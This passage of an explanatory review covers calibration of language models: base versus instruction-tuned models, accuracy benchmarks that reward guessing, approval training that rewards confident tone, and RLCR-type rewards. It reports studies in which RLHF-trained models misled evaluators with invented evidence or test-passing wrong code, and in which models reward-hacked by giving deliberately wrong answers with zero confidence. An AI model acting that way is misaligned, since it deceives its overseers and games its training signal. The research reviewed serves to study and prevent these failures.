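| A model is semantically calibrated if and only if no adjustment to the probability of its most likely answer, based on its semantic confidence, would lower its log loss. | Proved, including a version for approximate calibration |
| Training a base model leaves no easily learned improvement of this kind. | Conjectured, with a proof of a weaker claim |
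| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution of answers. | Conjectured. They prove that a small addition to the model could compute the adjustment if it had these predictions at each point in the response, but not that training would find it. |

The weaker claim in the second row is the theorem about multicalibration and network size. The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training data. To be calibrated on several kinds of question at once, a model must be able to tell them apart, which should be easy for subjects as different as trivia and mathematics.

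### Which language models are calibrated?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They used two datasets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, at primary-school level, and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each question, they sampled 50 responses and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching wasn't enough.

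Each of the six configurations used either a base model or an instruction-tuned one, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The model answered with a word or phrase, with a full sentence, or by reasoning step by step before giving an answer. There were more than 650 evaluations in total.

| Response | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | Nearly all well calibrated | Often overconfident |
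| Full sentence | Nearly all well calibrated | Often overconfident |
| Step by step (mathematics) | Underconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated when they answered directly, and more accurate models were not noticeably better calibrated. Semantic calibration didn't improve with size, whereas earlier studies had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions does.

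Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of step-by-step answers to the difficulty of predicting the result of a long calculation before starting it. The subject isn't the cause, because the same base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately. On GSM8K, for example, the step-by-step answers were underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 responses gave something else, so the semantic confidence was well below the accuracy of the most common answer.

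They also tested the proposed cause more directly. They trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to predict each model's distribution of final answers on GSM8K from the question alone. The models whose answers the add-on predicted well were also better calibrated. This is a correlation on one dataset and one family of models, but the test didn't use the correct answers, so it wasn't just another measure of calibration.

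The way an instruction-tuned model is trained seems to affect its calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version then further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair. The version fine-tuned only on examples, using cross-entropy, remained fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. DPO doesn't use a proper loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after it, though it doesn't rule it out.

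More recent papers describe the same problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when they improve accuracy. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tests its correction method on four open models trained with RLHF or DPO, chosen because they were notably poorly calibrated. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) names reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning as threats to calibration, but cites Nakkiran and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

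Unlike the image classifiers, all the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were well calibrated when answering directly. They think this is because developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often keep training as long as accuracy improves.

Even a base model that answers directly may be miscalibrated on questions where people commonly write something false. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of TruthfulQA, a dataset built around popular misconceptions.

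## What do accuracy and approval objectives do to stated confidence?

After pretraining, developers usually train and select language models for correct answers or for approval from human raters. Neither objective is a proper score, so the reasons for expecting a base model to be calibrated no longer apply. A model scored on accuracy does better by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know, and raters tend to give higher ratings to answers that sound sure.

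### Guessing never costs anything

With a correctness-only reward, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this holds whatever a model believes about which answer is correct. Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence.

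This kind of scoring also ignores any confidence the model states. "It was 4 March, but I'm only 5% sure" scores the same as "It was definitely 4 March", so the reward doesn't favour the honest version.

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
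| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. o4-mini led only because it guessed more often. When the prompt offered credit only for correct answers, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

Most prominent benchmarks score answers this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations featured on four leaderboards in mid-2025 and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that one, WildBench, may favour guessing. It grades responses to real user chats out of 10, and its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user but 5 or 6 for a fair response with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scores can encourage guessing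 even if nobody trains on them directly.

Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence in each answer has a calibration error of zero.

### What a penalty for errors changes

The simplest remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

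p − (1 − p)L

from giving it. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 1, answering pays above 50% confidence. With L = 3 it pays above 75%, and with L = 9 above 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, which is the case where guessing always pays.

A grader can create the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers by giving partial credit for declining. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" scores t, answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being correct is above t. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers and 0 for declining, that threshold is 75%, so the penalty is equivalent to 75% credit for declining.

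Penalties of this kind are common in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an *open rubric*. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the stakes, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry. If the prompt doesn't give the penalty, a model that declines at the wrong threshold loses points even if it correctly estimates its chance of being right. They acknowledge that people rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

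One penalty reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below one threshold, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. A range of penalties reveals more. Suppose t is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and the model gives its answer whenever t is below some cut-off c. Let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score over all values of t is

1/2 + a/2 − (a − c)²/2.

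The last term is half the Brier score, with c as the stated confidence, so the best cut-off is the model's real probability of being right. Testing a model at many penalties therefore comes close to scoring its confidence directly, which is what rewards that include a proper score do.

### Four models with the rule stated

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines. The researchers ran the test on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the consistency check and then with it.

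| Model | No rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. For GPT-5, it cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

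When the prompt stated the rule, the method won for all four models at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). At penalty 0, declining to answer can't improve the score, so the researchers instead asked the model to pick the better of its two answers.

The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but they were still overconfident and answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so a model that always declined would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the prompt offered 75% credit for declining.

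The experiment shows that open rubrics can change which method looks better, but because it only changed prompts, it doesn't show what a model would learn from training on those rubrics.

### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the "hallucination rate" as

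wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Reported | Hallucination rate |
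|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate of 11% means it was wrong on about 5% of all the questions. The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. Carbon's net score was 54 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 48. Opus's net score and hallucination rate imply that it was right on about 65% of the questions and wrong on about 17%. Opus would therefore rank higher on accuracy alone, but Carbon ranks higher with the penalty.

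A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Conversely, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%, so it is wrong on about 12% of the questions, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Its lead comes from answering more questions correctly rather than from guessing less.

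"Hallucination rate" can also refer to different measures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 2% at the model's September launch.

At least one prominent ranking now gives some credit for declining to answer. In its overall Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. If a model answers half of the questions correctly and a quarter incorrectly, and declines the rest, an extra guess raises its expected score only if the guess is more than about two-thirds likely to be correct.

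### Facts that appear only once

Accuracy scoring can explain why models keep guessing, but they start producing false statements earlier, when they are trained to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that this would happen even if the training text contained no errors. A model can learn Einstein's birthday because it appears in many documents. Other birthdays may appear in only one obituary or not at all, and no pattern lets a model work out a date it hasn't read.

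Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how many such facts are missing. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is close to the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in similar text will be missing from the training text. A model that imitates the text will state a date for these anyway, and the date will almost always be wrong.

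Their theorem puts the error rate, with high probability, at no less than

share of facts seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration. If N is a billion, 20% of the facts appear once and δ is zero, the bound is about 19%. The bound still holds when the training text often contains "I don't know", because the count of facts seen once excludes those cases.

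A more general theorem covers false statements with other causes by comparing writing true statements with recognizing them. Suppose someone uses the model's probabilities to sort statements into true and false, on a test that is half valid text and half random errors. The model's error rate in writing is then at least about twice the error rate of this sorting, minus corrections like those above. A model may therefore write falsehoods because its design is unsuited to the task. For example, language models often miscount letters because they process text as tokens.

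### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The quantity δ is defined over all responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability. It is the difference between how often the model produces these responses and how often they occur in the training text. Training on cross-entropy tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss.

The theorem implies that the model must make errors if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model trained to avoid hallucinations "should be poorly calibrated". This need not conflict with the goal of calibrated answers, because they are referring to the distribution of texts the model writes, which is calibrated if it matches the training text. For answers to be calibrated, the model's stated probability that an answer is true has to match how often such answers are right.

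Suppose someone asks a model for a birthday that was not in its training text. A base model might give each of the 365 dates an equal probability. This is calibrated both semantically and as a prediction of text, but whichever date the model writes will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If the model replies "I don't know", it departs from the training text, where people who mention a birthday usually state it. It could also reply "4 March, with a confidence of 0.3%", and its stated confidence would be calibrated.

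The theorem therefore doesn't restrict models that state their confidence honestly instead of imitating text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues would often prefer that a model abstain rather than give a guess labelled with 0.3% confidence, since some users ignore such warnings.

### Approval rewards sounding sure

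Accuracy scoring ignores stated confidence, but human raters react to it. They can always see how confident an answer sounds, but they often can't check whether it is true. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined human preference datasets used to train language models and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied how assertive responses were and found that this skewed how many factual errors raters perceived in them.

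Reward models also learn to prefer high stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) attached high or low confidence scores to otherwise identical responses. The reward models tended to favour high confidence, even when the response was one that raters had rejected. If high confidence raises the reward equally for right and wrong answers, a model maximises its reward by always stating high confidence. Leng and colleagues found that RLHF did tend to make models state more confidence than their accuracy justified.

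"Taming Overconfidence in LLMs: Reward Calibration in RLHF" proposes two remedies. One trains the reward model on responses with explicit confidence scores, so that it gives higher rewards to high confidence in good responses and to low confidence in bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. If a response scores above the running average, stating high confidence increases the reward, and if it scores below, high confidence reduces it. Both methods reduced calibration error in tests on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with performance comparable to that of standard training. Neither needs a set of correct answers to check responses against, which makes them less expensive to use. But stated confidence then follows the reward model's scores, so a false answer that appeals to raters will still get high confidence.

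Training on approval can change the content of answers as well as their tone. In an early demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. RLHF made the models' answers more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming tasks. On the passages, the trained models sometimes invented evidence or quoted it selectively. In programming, they wrote incorrect code that passed simple tests or was hard to read. The models were small by current standards, and the short time limit made the evaluators easier to mislead than experts with time to check would be.

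*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely a model's claims matched the probabilities it assigned to them internally, and found that RLHF weakened the match. If this finding is general, a model trained with RLHF may still have a useful estimate of its own uncertainty but no longer express it in its answers.

### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

A model can become overconfident even when the reward is a proper score. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, traced one such case to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used to train models to reason. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which causes the overconfidence.

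Suppose the true probability of yes is 0.7, the model gives two responses, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The table shows the reward for saying 0.8 minus the average reward for the two responses.

| Outcome | Probability | Before dividing | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 | +0.06 | +1 |
| No | 0.3 | −0.14 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | +0.4 |

Before the division, the two responses do equally well on average because both are 0.1 away from the true probability. The Brier score balances them by making the gap between their scores larger when the rarer outcome occurs. The division removes that difference in size and leaves only the sign, so the higher response scores better on average whenever yes is more likely than no. The same happens with responses of 0.8 and 0.9, or 0.98 and 0.99, so training keeps pushing the model towards certainty. Absolute error creates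 the same incentive, since an answerer who is 51% sure does best by claiming to be certain.

Bereket and Leskovec found this overconfidence both on artificial data and when models predicted the results of real biological experiments. Two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated models on the same kinds of task, and removing the division from GRPO fixed its miscalibration. The problem is easier to miss in mathematics, where most training questions have one correct answer that the model can find by working longer, so near-certainty is often justified. It matters more for experiments and forecasts, where some uncertainty remains however long the model thinks. Removing the division doesn't help if the reward ignores stated confidence, because the model then gets no more reward for honest probabilities than for exaggerated ones.

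## Can a model be rewarded for both a correct answer and an honest confidence?

If a model is rewarded only with a proper score for its stated confidence, to discourage confident guessing, it can score well by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting almost no confidence in it. Proper scores work for weather forecasters because they can't change how uncertain the weather is, whereas a model chooses the answer its confidence is about.

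### Why the Brier score alone rewards wrong answers

Suppose a model gives an answer that has a probability p of being right, and honestly states p as its confidence. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 for an answer that is 70% likely to be right. The expected reward reaches its maximum, 0, only when p is 1 or 0. A model can rarely be certain that its answer is right, but it can nearly always get the maximum reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. For example, it could answer "banana" when someone asks who signed a treaty.

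Damani and colleagues solve this by adding 1 to the reward when the answer is right. An honest answer then has an expected reward of

p − p(1 − p) = p².

When the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward always rises with p, the probability that its answer is correct. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

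The balance between the two parts matters. If the Brier term counts double and the bonus stays at 1, the expected reward is

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative when p is below 0.5. On any question where the model's best answer is less than 50% likely to be right, it does better to give a wrong answer on purpose.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score alone | Brier score plus 1 if right (RLCR) | Double Brier score plus 1 if right |
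|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call such deliberate errors "confidence reward hacking" in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

Damani and colleagues prove that, for any bounded proper score, a large enough bonus for correct answers removes the incentive to give a wrong answer on purpose. No bonus is large enough for the log score, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. Under the log score with a bonus of 1, a model that is less than about 65% sure earns a higher expected reward from a deliberate error than from an honest attempt.

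### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The model was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. To make some questions uncertain, the researchers deleted one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They trained the model with GRPO but left out its division by the standard deviation, because that division causes overconfidence.

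The strongest alternative in their comparison was a separate classifier. They first trained a model on correctness alone, then trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict which of its answers were right. The classifier has no influence on the answers, so it can't encourage deliberate errors, but this approach requires training and running two large models.

The table gives results on ordinary HotpotQA questions, with both paragraphs present, and average results across six other datasets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

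| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA Brier score | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

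On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error. Its accuracy was 0.9 points lower than with correctness-only training, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 test questions. The base model was badly overconfident, even though Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models of the same family were semantically calibrated when they answered directly. A model can therefore have well-calibrated answer probabilities without being able to state them.

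RLCR's Brier score of 0.21 is less impressive, because a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would score about 0.235. Most of the improvement over correctness-only training therefore came from learning how often the model is right overall, and much less came from learning which answers are wrong.

Calibration also transferred only partly to other datasets. On these, RLCR had an ECE of 0.21, less than half that of correctness-only training. That is still a large error, equivalent to stating 80% confidence and being right 59% of the time. The classifier was slightly worse, at 0.24.

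On mathematics, the classifier was better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues trained another set of models on 15,000 problems with numerical answers. RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for correctness-only training, and accuracy was about 73% in all three cases. But given a right and a wrong answer picked at random, the classifier gave the right one more confidence 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR.

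RLCR's calibration caught up when the researchers first trained the model on 500 analyses of possible errors, written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its ECE fell to 0.08 on mathematics, and to 0.18 on other kinds of question, the lowest of any method. But its accuracy on those other questions was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. Damani and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

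The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis did. When the RLCR model had to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses became less than half as long. Adding an analysis to the correctness-only model reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Stated confidence can also improve accuracy. When Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to a question and weighted each response's vote by its stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than with a plain majority vote. But on unfamiliar datasets, models trained with RLCR often gave mutually exclusive answers confidences that added up to more than 1. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends RLCR to models that give several answers with a probability for each.

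### Which rewards are safe from deliberate errors?

Tan and colleagues describe every reward of this type that doesn't encourage deliberate errors. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They assume that both functions are smooth. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right expects

p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c).

For honesty to be the best policy, f and g have to change in step. Their slopes must be

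f′(c) = w(c) and g′(c) = −w(c) × c/(1 − c)

for some weight w(c) that is never negative. The slope of the expected reward is then w(c)(p − c)/(1 − c). It is positive while the stated confidence is below p and negative above it, so no statement does better than p. If the weight is positive everywhere, every other statement does worse.

The model also needs a reason to give its best answer. If it is honest, its expected reward is p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). When p rises slightly, the changes in f and g cancel, which leaves a slope of f(p) − g(p). This difference is smallest at p = 0, because f rises with confidence and g falls. It is therefore enough to check one point:

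f(0) ≥ g(0).

In other words, *at zero confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one*. The Brier score alone fails this test because, at 0% confidence, a right answer gets −1 and a wrong one gets 0. RLCR just passes because both get 0. With the double Brier term, it fails because they get −1 and 0 again.

The log score fails the test, however large the bonus is, if the model can state a confidence arbitrarily close to zero, but developers can set a minimum. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the lowest confidence a model could state was 1/202, or about 0.5%. With that minimum, a log score multiplied by 0.19, plus a bonus of 1, passes the test.

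### The link to penalties for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold. Averaging this score over many thresholds comes close to scoring confidence directly, as the previous section showed.

Suppose the model states a confidence c, and the scorer treats this as a promise to answer whenever the threshold is below c and to decline otherwise. If the scorer gives each threshold a weight w(t), the average reward is

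f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a right answer, and

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

These functions have the slopes required above. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Jiayun Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *BAS* (Sean Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already used scores built this way to train or evaluate models. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that passes their test is such an average, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

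RLCR corresponds to the weights w(t) = 2(1 − t), which give less weight to high thresholds. Equal weights instead give a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues call this the Brier-log hybrid because it resembles half the RLCR reward at low confidence and penalizes confident errors as heavily as the log score does.

Rewarding only correctness also passes the test, with a weight of zero everywhere and a fixed amount of 1 for right answers. It avoids encouraging deliberate errors, but without rewarding honest confidence.

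### Do models learn to answer wrongly on purpose?

Damani and colleagues did not demonstrate such hacking on practical datasets, but Tan and colleagues did, mainly with Qwen2.5-3B. In their version of HotpotQA, "easy" questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, while "hard" questions came with neither, so the model had to answer those from what it had learned in training.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, all | ECE | Brier score |
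|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 42.0% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Log score plus 1 if right | 20.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Double Brier score plus 1 if right | 53.0% | 9.6% | 28.6% | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 41.7% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Reduced log score plus 1 if right | 62.7% | 20.9% | 41.9% | 0.10 | 0.23 |

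Training on the Brier score alone or the log score alone destroyed the model's ability to answer. With the double Brier term, accuracy fell by less than a sixth on easy questions but by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gave up when it was unsure. The two rewards that pass the test kept accuracy close to that of training on correctness alone.

The hacked models have the best ECE and Brier scores in the table. A developer who compared models on calibration, or even on the Brier score, would prefer a model that always answers wrongly and reports zero confidence. RLCR's reward is a better measure because it equals accuracy minus the Brier score. By this measure, RLCR gets 0.21, the double Brier reward gets 0.17, and training on the Brier score alone gets 0.

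Some responses from the end of training with the double Brier reward show how the model gave up. For one question, it wrote the same company name all eight times, with a confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. For another, it answered "Hog" twice with similar confidence, but the other six times it gave responses such as "Unknown" or "No information" with a confidence of 0. The scoring counted those six responses as wrong answers.

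Two other small models behaved similarly on the hard questions. Accuracy was lower with the double Brier reward than with correctness-only training, at 14% versus 21% for Qwen3-4B and 7% versus 17% for Gemma 4 E2B. Qwen3-4B declined to answer 53% of the hard questions after training with the double Brier reward, compared with 6% after correctness-only training.

But an incentive to hack doesn't always lead to hacking. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the double Brier reward reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 42% to almost zero. On BigMath, which is generally easier, the same reward left accuracy at 67%, and it had little effect even on the hardest third of the problems, where the model was right only 32% of the time. Gemma 4 E2B didn't lose accuracy when trained on the log score with a bonus of 1. Tan and colleagues can't yet predict when hacking will occur.

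Conversely, a reward that passes the test can still reduce accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen2.5-3B was right 42% of the time after correctness-only training, 41% after RLCR and only 26% after training with the Brier-log hybrid. The test concerns which behaviour earns the most reward, but the model still has to learn that behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for overconfidence favour low-confidence responses early in training. These are wrong more often, so the model has fewer correct answers to learn from.

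An expected reward of p² may also give a model too little incentive to attempt very hard questions. If its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of only 0.01 under RLCR, compared with 0.1 under correctness-only reward. This may help explain why Qwen3-4B still declined to answer 25% of the hard HotpotQA questions after RLCR, about as often as before training.

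Declining to answer is a hack only if the developer wanted the model to try. A developer who wants a model to say "Unknown" whenever it is less than 50% sure could deliberately use the double Brier reward, and Tan and colleagues describe how to construct other rewards that favour declining at low confidence.

### How the choice of reward affects over- and underconfidence

All the rewards that pass the test favour honesty, but they penalize misstated confidence differently. Suppose a model's answer is 70% likely to be right. Under RLCR, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 compared with stating 0.7. Under the Brier-log hybrid, stating 0.9 lowers it by 0.13 and stating 0.5 by 0.05, so the hybrid favours erring on the low side when the right confidence is uncertain.

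Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that lean the other way. The table compares a mild and a strong version with the other rewards. The last two columns show how far Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence exceeded its accuracy after training.

| Reward | Cost of stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 | Cost of stating 0.5 instead of 0.7 | Overconfidence on BigMath | Overconfidence on modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
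| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 32 points | 55 points |
| Leans strongly to overconfidence | 0.004 | 0.006 | 18 points | 23 points |
| Leans mildly to overconfidence | 0.018 | 0.024 | 4 points | 1 point |
| RLCR | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2 points | 6 points |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.13 | 0.05 | 1 point | 5 points |

The strongly leaning reward left the model very overconfident, but this may be due less to the direction of the lean than to its penalties for misstating confidence, which are so small that they provide little training signal. Results for the other three rewards differ by only a few points and don't always follow the predicted order. Every reward left Qwen3-4B overconfident on the modified HotpotQA questions, by 15 points for RLCR and 18 for the hybrid.

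Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The RLCR model had an ECE of just 0.02 on BigMath overall, but it was underconfident by 9 points on the easiest third of the problems and overconfident by 19 points on the hardest third. The RLCR reward doesn't require calibration within groups, although a model that could recognize the hard problems would get more reward by stating less confidence on them.

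### Training the confidence separately

Another way to avoid deliberate errors is to fix the answer before scoring the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) does this with Llama 3 8B. The model answers a question, then states its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. Training rewards only the stated confidence, using the log score. The model can't improve its reward by changing an answer it has already given, so no bonus for correctness is needed. The method also limits how close the confidence, as a probability, can get to 0 or 1, so that the log score stays finite.

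They trained the model on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and report substantially better calibration, including on tasks absent from training. Before training, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.35. Estimating confidence from how often repeated answers agreed gave 0.11, but this requires generating many answers to each question. The two methods from Leng and colleagues that correct a reward model's preference for high confidence had ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36, hardly different from no correction, perhaps because neither checks answers against the truth.

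Once the answers are fixed, a model can learn to state its confidence through supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this with a version of the Brier score applied to the probabilities the model gives to each possible confidence value. The paper proves that this loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to its true chance of being right.

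Training only the confidence doesn't improve the answers. A developer who wants both can train for correctness first and confidence afterwards, as with Damani and colleagues' classifier, or give the two parts of a response separate rewards. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. According to Tan and colleagues, its reward is based on the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and isn't proper. Absolute error on a single right-or-wrong outcome rewards exaggeration. But if the smoothed measure averages many attempts at the same question, its typical value will be close to the true probability, and the incentive to exaggerate largely disappears.

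*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps RLCR's joint reward for the answer and its confidence, but also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning.

If a question comes with a fixed list of options, the model doesn't need to state its confidence in words, because developers can read the probability it gives to each option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a simple reward for this case. The model picks option a at random, with its own probability pₐ, and the reward is yₐ − pₐ, where yₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. Standard reinforcement learning multiplies this reward by the direction that makes the chosen option more likely, ∇log pₐ. The average update is therefore

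Σ pₐ(yₐ − pₐ)∇log pₐ = Σ (yₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (yₐ − pₐ)².

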